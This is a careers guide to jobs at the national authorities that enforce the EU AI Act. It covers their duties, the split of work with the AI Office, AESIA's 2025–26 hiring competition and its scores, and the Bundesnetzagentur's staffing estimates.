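# Careers at the national authorities that enforce the EU AI Act

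## What the national authorities do and which ones have been named

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages that run to 2028. Its requirements depend on what a system is used for. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Strict requirements apply to high-risk systems, which are those used for a purpose listed in the law, such as hiring, education or policing, or in a regulated product such as a medical device. Users must be told when they are talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes must be labelled. Most other AI systems are subject to few or no obligations. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models,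 which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the Act for general-purpose AI models and some AI systems. Authorities in the 27 member states are responsible for most other AI systems, and they need staff. At present these authorities can do less than the text of the Act suggests, and some countries may not have set theirs up yet.

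### The national bodies and their duties

Every member state needs at least one market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether AI systems comply with the AI Act and can order corrections, withdrawals and fines. The name comes from product safety law. The AI Act treats AI systems as products and extends to them Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, under which inspectors remove faulty toys from shops. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* also lists remote monitoring and access to documentation, data sets and source code among these authorities' powers. In each country, one of the authorities also serves as the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other member states.

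A notifying authority has the narrower task of approving and monitoring the organisations that certify AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a reference website on the Act, explains that outside certification applies only to some biometric systems and to products whose own safety rules already require it. Notifying authorities will therefore probably offer far fewer jobs.

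Each country has also had to list the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as Latvia's Ombudsman. These bodies do not enforce the AI Act, but they can obtain documents about high-risk AI systems through the market surveillance authority. If the documents are not enough to show whether someone's rights were violated, these bodies can ask the authority to test the system.

Article 70 sets the terms on which the market surveillance and notifying authorities work. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current law, the article obliges them to act independently, impartially and without bias, and obliges governments to provide adequate money, technology and people. The staffing clause is fairly specific. An authority must have enough personnel "permanently available" with an in-depth understanding of:

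- AI technologies, data and data computing
- personal data protection and cybersecurity
- fundamental rights
- health and safety risks
- existing standards and legal requirements, which in practice include product law

Staff hired to meet these requirements would have mixed backgrounds, and machine-learning engineers may well be a minority. Article 70 itself sets no minimum headcount and no penalty for having too few staff. Governments must review the authorities' needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether their resources are sufficient, with the next report due by August 2027. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, where the member states meet, for discussion and possible recommendations. The workload is considerable. The Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act* counted 88 responsibilities at national level in the original law.

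### The division of work with the AI Office

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law that amended the AI Act, moved part of the enforcement to Brussels. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates its publication to 24 July 2026, and the law entered into force three days later. The new division of enforcement has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

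Since that date the AI Office alone supervises companies that build an AI system on their own general-purpose AI model, or on a model from another company in the same group. It is also the sole supervisor of AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, as designated by the Commission under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The AI Office supervises ChatGPT on both grounds. OpenAI makes both the model and the product, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, as the fortnightly digest *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October.

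National authorities keep the rest, and the rest is large. It takes in any system whose maker licensed the model from someone else, and any system that involves no general-purpose model at all. Some systems stay national even when one company made both model and system:

- those related to products under EU safety law
- those in critical infrastructure
- those that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide, the last only where the system is directly connected with their financial services
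- those for the administration of justice

AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, describes much the same exceptions.

The AI Office's exclusive authority covers the providers of these systems but usually not their users. Under the Act, an employer who uses a large developer's chatbot to screen job applications is a "deployer", and the national authority supervises that employer.

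National staff may also become involved in the AI Office's cases. A market surveillance authority that suspects a breach in an area the AI Office supervises can send it a reasoned request through the single point of contact, and the AI Office must reply within four months on whether it will act. The AI Office can ask a national authority to carry out an inspection on its behalf, or appoint experts and investigators from national authorities if their employer agrees. A national inspector could therefore work on a case against a frontier developer, though the law does not guarantee it.

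### What there is to enforce before December 2027

According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI had just postponed the largest part of their future workload, the requirements for high-risk AI systems. These requirements now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

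Two sets of rules remain for now. The bans have applied since February 2025, and since 2 December 2026 they have also covered AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, though providers of older systems that generate synthetic images, sound, video or text had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output. The AI Office supervises many of the best-known products covered by both sets of rules. National authorities are more likely to handle a small "nudification" app built on someone else's model, or an employer using emotion-recognition cameras.

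The other work is preparation. National authorities have until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision. They may also advise small companies. Before the high-risk rules apply, they need complaint procedures, test methods and a division of labour with neighbouring regulators. Someone who joins in 2027 will probably write a lot of guidance and internal procedures. There will be little work investigating high-risk AI systems before 2028.

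### A hypothetical case: the CV-screening complaint

The following case is hypothetical and set in spring 2028, because no authority can yet handle such a case under the high-risk rules. A software company with an annual turnover of €8 million sells employers a tool that ranks CVs. The tool is built on a language model licensed from a larger developer, and the company released it in January 2028. If the company had released it before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules would apply only after a significant change in its design. A rejected applicant suspects that the tool marks down women who have taken parental leave, and complains.

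A **case handler** receives the complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain under Article 85, but the article requires the authority only to take complaints into account, so the case handler has discretion over which ones to pursue. The handler checks whether CV ranking is a listed high-risk use, which it is, and who made the model. The case stays national because the company licensed the model. In a country with several market surveillance authorities, a **coordinator** decides which one takes the case. The coordinator also informs the equality body, because Article 79 requires cooperation with fundamental rights bodies when those rights are at stake.

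The authority then requests documents. A **lawyer** drafts the request, since the authority may ask only for what is strictly necessary and must protect trade secrets. A **technical examiner** specifies what to ask for, namely the technical documentation and the data sets the company used to train, validate and test the tool. The company must give full access to these, where appropriate through a programming interface. If it sends false or misleading information, it risks a separate fine.

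The examiner then tests the system. They might submit several hundred pairs of CVs that differ only by a year of parental leave and compare the rankings. If the licensed model seems to be the cause and its developer will not explain, the authority can turn to the AI Office, which has 30 days to hand over whatever it considers relevant. The examiner may see the source code only if it is needed to assess conformity and testing based on the data and documentation has been exhausted or proved insufficient.

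Suppose the tool does rank the parental-leave CVs lower. To turn that measurement into a finding, the lawyer has to establish which requirement of the Act the company failed to meet, whether the evidence would hold up in court, and how the company responds when it exercises its right to be heard. The examiner may have to repeat tests at this stage, because a gap that looks convincing can have an innocent explanation in the job description.

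If the authority confirms the breach, it orders the company to correct the tool, withdraw it from the market or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the authority can provisionally ban the tool in its own country. The coordinator then notifies the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must restrict the tool too. If any of them objects, the Commission has six months to decide.

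The company could also be fined. The maximum for this type of breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. This company's turnover is €8 million, so its maximum fine is €240,000. For a company of this size, the order to withdraw would probably do more harm. In some countries a court imposes the fine, so the lawyer also has to persuade a judge.

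The four job titles are shorthand. The Act prescribes none of them, and one person in a small authority may do two of the jobs. Only one of the four jobs consists mainly of testing software.

### Which countries have named their authorities

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the designations, found that a week before the deadline most were behind schedule and many had announced nothing. In March 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted single points of contact for eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's public list. The list still had eight in April, and for three of them (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) the national decision awaited final adoption. The delay also affected the law itself. In the recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council of the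 EU cite late national preparation as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

The Future of Life Institute keeps a more detailed count. It rates a country "clear" if it has designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, "partial" if it has named one of them, announced its plans or drafted a law, and "unclear" if it has designated neither.

| Rating on 17 June 2026 | Number | Countries |
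|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9 | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| Partial | 12 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Unclear | 6 | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Since that count, Germany has passed the KI-MIG, a law that names the authorities enforcing the AI Act there. It has been in force since 29 July 2026. If nothing else had changed, the count would now be 10 clear, 11 partial and 6 unclear, but other countries may have made progress too. By June, Poland's bill had passed the lower house of parliament, and Greece expected a draft law that month.

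Neither count is reliable for a single country. Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta all had a "clear" rating in June although the Commission's April list showed a blank for each of them, so a blank there is weak evidence that an authority is missing. An applicant also can't assume that a "clear" rating means the authorities' remit is complete. Denmark's rating rests on a 2025 law that designated three market surveillance authorities, but in August 2026 the responsible ministry said it was still working on naming supervisors for the transparency rules, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The bill to name them had lapsed when Denmark held an election in March, and the ministry expected to reintroduce it in the coming parliamentary year.

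### Three ways to organise the work

Countries have chosen different structures, and the structure probably affects recruitment more than the date of designation does.

Spain created a new agency, AESIA, in 2023 and has had to recruit for it. Poland plans a similar body. Its bill, which was awaiting approval by the upper house on 17 June 2026, would set up a Commission on Development and Safety of AI as market surveillance authority and single point of contact. A new body has no staff to reassign, so it has to fill posts of every kind, including management, within a short period, which is good for outsiders. But the law, budget and building it depends on may all arrive late.

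Germany gave the main role to an existing regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency), which oversees telecommunications and energy networks. Italy likewise chose its cybersecurity agency, and Lithuania its communications regulator. An existing agency already has a personnel department, pay grades and a vacancy page. It can also move its own staff into the new unit, so it may never advertise some of the posts publicly.

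In the Netherlands and Ireland, many sectoral bodies share the work. The Dutch draft law of April 2026 lists ten, and Ireland designated 15 existing bodies in 2025. Each is likely to need only a few people and to want them to know its sector, such as medical devices or banking. The job titles may not include the word "AI". Ireland is also adding a central National AI Office, which is separate from the Commission's AI Office. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute expected the Irish office to open by 2 August and take over as single point of contact.

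The categories overlap because the Act pushes every country partly towards the sectoral model. By default, AI in a regulated product goes to the authority that already supervises that product, and AI in financial services goes to the financial supervisor. For police, migration and justice uses, a country must choose its data protection authority or a body with equivalent independence. So even in Spain or Germany, some of the jobs are outside the authority that gets the most press coverage.

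### How to follow the changes

The most convenient source of regular updates is the EU AI Act Newsletter, which Risto Uuk still writes and the Future of Life Institute publishes every two weeks. Each issue summarises official developments and then outside analysis, with links to the originals.

Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter* covers designations less thoroughly than its reputation might suggest. It published twelve issues between July and December 2025, the months around the missed deadline, and none of their headlines concerned national authorities. The headlines were about general-purpose models, the code of practice for them and the plan to delay the high-risk rules. The newsletter is more useful for checking whether authorities have started work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published on 24 November 2026, reported that member states had compared their experience of market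 surveillance, sandboxes and prohibited practices at the AI Board on 18 November, so some of them had evidently started work in these areas.

A job seeker can use it as an alert and look elsewhere for the details. The Institute's country overview names the authorities and gives the date of its last update. ADAPT Centre's *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* introduces a database of the national bodies. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, has a directory that separates official designations from proposals, though its information dates from early January 2026. When a national law passes, a job seeker can then check the vacancy page of each authority it names, including the sectoral ones.

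The newsletter also helps with interviews. The November issue links to the Commission's draft template for fundamental rights impact assessments, which is open for consultation until 15 January 2027. From 2 December 2027, certain users of high-risk AI systems must complete these assessments and send the results to the market surveillance authority, so a candidate who has read the draft will know something about the paperwork the authority will receive.

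## How Spain's AESIA hires

The Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) ran a competition for 19 permanent posts in 2025 and 2026 and published the candidates' marks. The records show in some detail how the new agency chose its staff and how hard the posts were to get.

The Spanish government approved AESIA's statute on 22 August 2023, almost a year before the AI Act entered into force. AESIA was probably the first agency in the EU created to supervise AI. It is based in A Coruña, Galicia. Its work includes advice and training as well as market surveillance, according to its *Resolución de la Dirección* (2025), the call for the 19 posts. None of its calls gives a planned or actual headcount, but it probably has dozens of staff rather than hundreds, since it advertised 29 contract posts in March 2025 and also employs civil servants.

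Although AESIA started early, its legal position is unsettled, and Spain's designation was still not final in April 2026. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) reported in September that AESIA has had full power to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025. The Act's chapter on penalties took effect that month, but it leaves each country to set its own penalty rules. Until Spain passes its AI law, companies could probably challenge a fine. An election would make an unfinished bill lapse, as happened in Denmark, so applicants should check the law's status.

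### Three ways in

AESIA reserves some posts for career civil servants and advertises them in the official gazette, the BOE. Its *Resolución de 10 de agosto de 2026* (2026) offered two, one for a secretary to the director and one for a deputy director who coordinates the AI inspectors and administrative staff. Only central state civil servants could apply, and they had 15 working days to do so. AESIA chooses among them at its discretion, without an exam. The deputy director must belong to group A1, the top category, which requires a university degree. That post pays a supplement of €41,536 a year on top of basic pay, and the secretary's pays €8,831. English at B2 (upper intermediate) counts in an applicant's favour for both. The *Resolución de 24 de abril de 2026* (2026) had advertised another secretary's post at the same grade and supplement.

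Outsiders can use this route only after passing a civil service competition, which often takes years of study. The route still matters to them because AESIA's inspectors are probably civil servants. Spanish law reserves the exercise of public powers for civil servants, and the contract posts described below involve only "support" for inspections.

The 19 posts were for permanent contract staff (*personal laboral fijo*), who have a permanent labour contract but are not career civil servants. Spaniards, other EU citizens, the spouses of either, and any foreigner legally resident in Spain could apply. Applicants needed a degree, and those with a foreign degree generally needed a Spanish certificate of recognition or equivalence. Total pay was €73,440 or €91,800, depending on the post.

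The third route is a temporary contract, under the same nationality rules. AESIA's *Resolución del Director General* (2025), a call of 7 March, offered ten such posts at €40,000. Applicants needed English at B2 and a degree in almost any subject, from computing to nursing, but no work experience. AESIA scored their qualifications out of 80 and an interview out of 20, with no exam. The contracts lasted 12 months and could be extended by up to 12 more, depending on performance. The duties were almost the same as those of the permanent graduates who earn €73,440. The posts were part of Spain's plan for spending EU recovery money, and no contract could outlast the plan. The EU fund makes its last payments in December 2026, so AESIA will need other money to offer such posts again.

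### The competition for 19 permanent posts

The call of 25 March 2025 covered nine profiles, with these main requirements:

- **General graduates (nine posts, two of them reserved for people with disabilities):** a degree in almost any subject, six months' experience in AI, digitalisation or IT, and English at C1 (advanced)
- **Technical specialists (three in IT and one each in mathematics, industry, and energy and environment):** a relevant degree, five years' professional experience, three years of AI projects, and English at B2
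- **Institutional relations specialist (one post):** a relevant degree, five years in marketing and institutional relations, and English at C1
- **Advisers (one each for communications, AI innovation and regulated sectors):** a relevant degree, three to eight years' experience, and English at C1

The advisers' posts paid €91,800 and all the others paid €73,440, so a graduate with six months' experience would earn as much as an engineer with five years'. The graduates help to design the regulatory sandbox, follow real-world tests and support supervision. The technical specialists write reports on AI systems and support inspections, and some also build AESIA's internal data tools. The communications adviser's duties include designing and running an AI safety institute.

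AESIA's *Resolución de 25 de marzo de 2025* (2025), the notice published in the gazette on 1 April, gave people 20 working days to apply. They applied online with a digital certificate valid in Spain and paid a €31.10 fee. They could apply for several profiles and sit a single exam. AESIA published a provisional list of admitted and excluded applicants and allowed ten working days for corrections. AESIA's *Resolución de la Dirección* (2025) of 26 June then approved the final lists, but it gives no totals for applicants or exclusions.

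The exam was a multiple-choice test of up to 100 questions in two hours. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one cost a quarter of a point, and a blank cost nothing. With four options per question, even a blind guess gains 0.06 points on average, so it was slightly better to answer everything. The syllabus had nine topics:

- the Spanish constitution
- administrative procedure
- the organisation of the public sector
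- AESIA itself
- the AI Act
- data protection
- the Digital Services Act
- open government
- gender equality

Candidates for mathematician and communications adviser posts prepared for the same exam paper, which was mostly about law and did not cover how AI systems work.

On 24 October 2025, AESIA's *Relación de personas aspirantes que superan la fase de oposición* (2025) listed the 68 people who had passed the competitive exam. The selection board could not set the pass mark below 35 out of 100. Marks on the list range from 35 to 90.5, so the board evidently chose the minimum.

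Those who passed had another 20 working days to prove that they met the requirements and to document their merits. The final score was 60% of the exam mark plus 40% of a second mark, made up of merits (out of 80) and an interview (out of 20). For the general graduates, the merits were:

| Merit | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Work experience beyond the required six months | 0.264 per month | 30 |
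| Further degree in AI or a related field | 24 for a doctorate, 16 for a master's | 24 |
| Courses of at least 20 hours on AI or other new technology | 3.5 each | 14 |
| English at C2, or French or Portuguese from B2 | 3 to 7 per language | 12 |

After weighting, a doctorate added 9.6 points to the final score, as much as 16 correct answers in the exam, and four short courses added 5.6 points.

The next eight months were the longest wait in the process. Of the 68 people who had passed the exam, 36 reached the interview stage, and one of them did not turn up. AESIA did not explain the drop in numbers when it published the final ranking. Some people probably lacked a certificate or enough documented experience, and others may have taken another job. One of the four top scorers in the exam was among those no longer on the lists. The interviews lasted up to an hour and covered the candidate's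 merits and suitability. AESIA's *Valoración entrevistas y relación de aspirantes* (2026), published on 23 June, lists marks from 1 to 20 for the graduate posts.

People who had qualified for several profiles then had three working days to rank them. AESIA's *Resolución de la Dirección* (2026) of 1 July awarded 15 of the 19 posts, about 15 months after the call. AESIA's *Nota informativa formalización de contratos* set 3 August for the successful candidates to sign their contracts at the agency's headquarters.

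### How strong the competition was

The lists can be used to count the candidates for each profile from the exam onwards. The exam column adds up to more than 68 because many people applied for more than one profile.

| Profile | Posts | Passed the exam | In the final ranking | Hired | Final scores of those hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General graduate, open | 7 | 57 | 30 | 7 | 63.3 to 75.1 |
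| General graduate, disability reserve | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 54.9 |
| IT specialist | 3 | 13 | 5 | 3 | 44.8 to 69.9 |
| Mathematics specialist | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 30.2 |
| Industry specialist | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Energy and environment specialist | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Institutional relations specialist | 1 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 64.6 |
| Communications adviser | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 60.2 |
| AI innovation adviser | 1 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 67.9 |
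| Regulated sectors adviser | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | – |

Four posts at AESIA stayed empty even though 20 people in the final ranking did not get one. The rules did not let AESIA move an unfilled post from one profile to another, or from the disability reserve to the open list. Three of the empty posts required unusual experience, such as eight years in regulated sectors, and the fourth was reserved for people with disabilities.

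After the exam and the document check, thirty people were still competing for the seven open graduate posts. The last person hired scored 63.25 and the next in line scored 60.47, a gap that a C2 certificate in English would have been just enough to close. The cutoff would have been 67 if three of the top six candidates had not taken specialist or adviser posts instead.

The technical posts were easier to get for those who met the requirements. Five people were left for three IT posts, and one of them took a graduate post instead. The third IT specialist got in with 44.8 points, less than a point ahead of the only person who missed out. Only one candidate was left for the mathematics post, with 39.25 in the exam and 5 out of 80 for merits. A total of 30 was still a valid pass, because the only minimum was 35 in the exam, which is worth 21 points after weighting.

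However, the scores are a poor guide to how good the candidates were, because each profile had its own scale for merits. One person applied for three profiles with the same exam mark and scored 82.9 as a general graduate, 69.9 as an IT specialist and 54.9 as an innovation adviser. Judging by the number of people left per post, which is better evidence, the advice that national posts are less competitive seems to have been right for experienced engineers at AESIA and wrong for general graduates. Even this is tentative, because the count leaves out everyone who failed the exam.

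### Preparing, waiting and moving

Most of the preparation has to happen before a call appears. Requirements and merits counted only if the applicant already had them on the closing date, so a course begun in May 2025 did not count. The English certificate, the recognition of a foreign degree and the digital certificate can each take a while to obtain. A degree taught entirely in English counted as proof of C1 English. The call did not require a certificate in Spanish, but applicants are unlikely to pass an exam on Spanish administrative law without reading the language well.

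The exam mark a candidate needs depends on the rest of their CV. Two of the seven graduates hired through the open list scored only 49 and 55.75 in the exam but had very strong merits, while someone with 79.25 and few merits did not get a post. A recent graduate would have needed about 74 in the exam to get one of these posts, assuming a relevant master's degree, four short courses, C2 English, no experience beyond the required six months and an average interview mark of 10.

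The 19 posts came from the 2024 public employment offer, which the government approved on 2 July 2024, almost nine months before the call. Anyone interested in AESIA may therefore get some advance notice by checking these annual offers as well as its vacancy page.

Hiring took 16 months from the call to the contract, and the successful candidates then began a six-month probation period, which runs until early February 2027. A good exam mark is therefore not enough reason to resign from a job or turn down another offer. If a new employee leaves or fails probation, the post goes to the next person in that profile's ranking, so the vacancy may never be advertised in a new call.

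The job is also based in A Coruña. Candidates sat the exam there, and applicants who hope to live elsewhere may want to ask about remote work before spending months studying. The city offers a little help with moving. The city council's draft agreement for 2026 sets aside a total of €10,000 for AESIA's relocated staff, which can go towards expenses such as rent, mortgage interest, nursery fees and medical costs (Ayuntamiento de A Coruña, 2026). Two families each claiming the maximum of €4,800 for illness would use nearly all of it. The agreement also covers access to Galician courses, which might help with a later application, since a B1 certificate in Galician or another official language earned five merit points for several of the specialist posts.

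## Jobs at the German and Dutch regulators

AESIA had to build a workforce almost from nothing. Germany has given most of the federal work to an existing regulator, and the Netherlands plans to divide its work among ten. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's Federal Network Agency, has about 3,000 staff, most of whom work on energy networks, telecommunications, post and railways. Perhaps 45 posts there would be for the AI Act, if the government funds them.

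A regulator of this size can fill some AI posts through internal transfers, and it pays its AI staff on the same scales as its other staff. Its job adverts may give a profession in the title and mention the subject of the work only in the details. But someone who joins to work on AI can later move to work on another digital law without changing employer.

### What the Bundesnetzagentur does, and with how many people

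Under the KI-MIG, which took effect on 29 July 2026, the Bundesnetzagentur is the market surveillance authority for every AI system that the law does not assign to another body. Its areas include AI in radio equipment, worker management, critical infrastructure and education (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). It also enforces the AI Act's bans and transparency rules in its own areas. It is Germany's single point of contact and central complaints office, and it runs a coordination centre for the other German authorities, a regulatory sandbox and an AI Service Desk, which was already advising small companies before the law passed.

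The government estimated in its March 2026 bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, that the agency needed 43 posts for this work. Of these, 33.2 were for specialist tasks and 9.8 for support, such as personnel and IT management. Among the specialist posts, 23 were in the higher service, which requires a master's-level degree. Another 7.7 were in the upper-intermediate service, for which a bachelor's degree is usually enough, and 2.5 were in the intermediate service, which people normally enter after vocational training.

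The bill also estimates the working time for each task. The table converts that time into posts at 1,600 hours a year, the rate implied by the bill's figures for smaller bodies. The total is 43 posts, so the support posts must be spread across the tasks.

| Task | What the staff do | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance | Check whether AI systems comply, including the sensitive uses described below | 17.8 |
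| Complaints | Receive complaints about any breach of the Act and forward those that belong elsewhere | 5.8 |
| Real-world tests | Deal with companies' requests to test high-risk AI systems outside the laboratory | 5.8 |
| Coordination centre | Help other authorities with difficult decisions and keep their interpretations consistent | 4.0 |
| Sandbox | Supervise companies that develop and test systems there | 3.3 |
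| Other support for innovation | Advise companies and contribute to technical standards | 1.9 |
| Single point of contact | Pass on enquiries and reports between Germany, the Commission and other countries | 1.8 |
| Fines | Run penalty proceedings | 1.7 |
| Certification | Approve organisations that certify AI systems | 1.0 |

Fewer than half of these people would investigate AI systems. A vacancy in "AI supervision" could also be a job in the complaints office, so applicants who want to investigate can ask which task it belongs to. The complaints office is the best fit for applicants with a bachelor's degree, since the bill assigns 58% of the office's working time to the upper-intermediate service. The higher service would do all of the coordination centre's work.

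The agency would also buy in some technical expertise. According to the bill, internal staff often have broad knowledge but don't specialise in particular fields of AI, so the coordination centre will need outside experts at first. A specialist in medical imaging models, for example, might work for the centre as a contractor without joining the agency. This need should shrink, according to the bill, as the agency builds up its own expertise.

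The latest estimate, from June 2026, is slightly higher, at 45 posts, 35.2 of them for specialist tasks. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the digital committee's list of changes to the bill, gave the coordination centre a role in training other authorities and provided for a joint committee with the federal states. It also gave the agency a non-public register of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure. Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues (2026), in *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses*, added two specialist posts for these changes, one in the higher service and one in the upper-intermediate service.

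### The independent chamber

Germany could have put its data protection commissioner in charge of supervising AI used in elections and by police, courts, and border and migration authorities. The government decided against this partly because AI specialists are scarce and two authorities would have competed for them.

The final law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), kept the alternative from the bill, an independent chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur. The chamber's three members are the agency's president and vice-presidents, and they decide by simple majority. The chamber may not take instructions from anyone. It has a secretariat and can call on the agency's staff, who answer only to the chamber's members while they work for it.

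Applicants are therefore unlikely to see many adverts for the chamber itself. They are more likely to join the agency and spend part of their time on the chamber's cases. The chamber may not have many cases, because state authorities supervise the AI systems used by the states' own public bodies, which include most German police forces. The chamber also has no say over whether the police may use a system in an individual case. It must report to parliament every year. Its first report, covering 2026, is due by 31 March 2027 and is worth reading before applying.

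### Other German employers

When the cabinet adopted the bill in February 2026, the industry association Bitkom referred to "just over 60" additional staff, which seems to contradict the figure of 43. However, Bitkom's *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026) was talking about the responsible authorities together, while the 43 posts are for the Bundesnetzagentur alone. The bill gives numbers of posts for four other federal bodies:

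| Body | AI Act work | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| BSI, the federal cybersecurity office | Supports market surveillance and, for now, approves certifiers of biometric systems | 13 |
| ZITiS, which provides technology to security agencies | Advises these agencies on AI systems and supports tests | 8 |
| BAuA, the federal institute for occupational safety | Passes German findings on unsafe or non-compliant systems to the Commission and other countries | 5 |
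| BfDI, the federal data protection commissioner | Writes joint guidance and discusses difficult cases with the Bundesnetzagentur | 4.6 |

Together with the Bundesnetzagentur's 33.2 specialist posts, these make 63.8. Bitkom did not explain its figure, but this is probably how it arose.

That sum leaves out two larger employers. One is BaFin, the financial supervisor, which is responsible for AI directly connected with regulated financial activities, such as a bank's credit scoring. The bill gives no number of posts for BaFin, but the working time it estimates is equivalent to about 20 posts, nearly all in the higher service. The companies BaFin supervises fund the agency through levies, so its hiring should depend less on the federal budget.

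The federal states would have the most work. Their inspectors already check products such as machinery and medical devices, and they now have to check the AI in them too. The government estimates that market surveillance would require work equivalent to about 170 posts across the 16 states, 86% of it in the upper-intermediate service. It extrapolated this from a survey of states that carry out about three quarters of such work. The number of vacancies may be lower, because a state could add AI to its existing inspectors' duties, and the law also lets states delegate the supervision of AI systems to the Bundesnetzagentur.

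The Bundesnetzagentur is responsible for the CV-screening tool from the hypothetical case if a private company uses it, and probably also if a bank does, because recruitment is not a financial activity. If a state ministry uses it, an authority of that state is responsible. State media authorities supervise AI that broadcasters and publishers use for journalism or advertising. In cases involving the federal tax administration, the Bundesnetzagentur needs the finance ministry's agreement before it can take enforcement action, and if they do not agree in time, the ministry takes over the case.

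Qualified applicants may also face the least competition in the states. *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz* (Kilian, 2026), a statement to the Bundestag, argues that a federal agency can attract and keep AI specialists more easily than the states can, because it has more leeway on pay and more interesting work. Kilian is on the board of an association of AI companies that wanted supervision centralised, and he gave no recruitment figures. Still, the argument is plausible for engineers, who are likely to have better-paid alternatives.

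### How many posts the government has paid for

All these figures are estimates of need. Neither the bill nor the budget committee's report funds any posts. Both leave the details to the budget negotiations of the coming years, where the Bundesnetzagentur has to compete with everything else the government wants to fund. The agency's AI work would cost about €13 million a year, plus €7 million in one-off costs. These amounts are small compared with the draft 2026 budget for the whole agency, which a Bundestag paper puts at €303 million.

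Moraht (2026) reported on 26 August, in *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher*, that the German government planned no further posts for the agency's work on digital services and platforms. The agency became the main supervisor for the Digital Services Act in 2024 and for the AI Act and the Data Act in 2026, and a law on political advertising is likely to follow. Moraht called the gap between planned posts and calculated need huge. Parliament can change the government's plans, so applicants should check the staffing plan in the adopted 2027 budget.

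Jobs at the Bundesnetzagentur may be hard to get despite this shortage. It seems to lack funded posts, so it may advertise few jobs and fill some of the work through transfers, which could make competition for each vacancy stronger. AESIA, by contrast, had funded posts but left four of them empty because it lacked suitable candidates. No published ranking of candidates, like the one in Spain, is available to show how strong the competition is.

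Even the full 45 posts might be too few. Kilian pointed out in March that Spain's AESIA had about 55 staff, although its remit was somewhat narrower and Spain's AI industry much smaller. The comparison is rough, because AESIA needs those people to run a whole agency, while the Bundesnetzagentur can rely on existing departments. Kilian asked for a mechanism that would let the staff grow without new budget negotiations each time.

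The digital committee instead added two evaluations, which the government must complete by the end of January 2028 and the end of July 2029. Only the second must consider the authorities' own view of their staffing. The requirements for most high-risk AI systems apply from December 2027, so the agency may have to handle its first cases under them before anyone formally reviews whether it has enough staff.

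### What a Bundesnetzagentur advert looks like

Two older Bundesnetzagentur adverts show the format, although neither is for AI work. *Volljurist\*in (m/w/d)* is for a lawyer in Bonn, and *IT-Referent\*in (w/m/d)* is for an IT officer in Berlin. Both offer "varied tasks in the higher service" and name one unit for which the person is "primarily" intended. The lawyer's unit runs an atlas of infrastructure for broadband expansion, and the IT officer's develops software. Neither subject appears in the job title. An advert from 2025 or 2026 for AI Act work would be a better guide.

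A job alert for "KI", the German abbreviation for AI, could therefore miss a relevant post. Searching the agency's vacancy page by profession and reading the description of the unit is safer. Applicants may also want to ask about the word "primarily" at the interview, since it suggests that the agency could place them elsewhere. They may want to confirm the location too, because the agency has offices in Bonn, Mainz and 44 other places.

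Some conditions come from general German rules. A *Volljurist* must have passed both German state examinations in law, which rules out most lawyers who trained abroad. They would have a better chance with adverts that accept a master's degree in a related subject. Employees in the higher service usually start at grade E13 of the federal pay agreement, and civil servants at A13. Employee posts are generally open to anyone allowed to work in Germany, but civil servant status normally requires German or other EU citizenship. Some AI posts may involve a security check, because the bill provides for a digital registry of classified documents. The working language is probably German, since both adverts are written in it.

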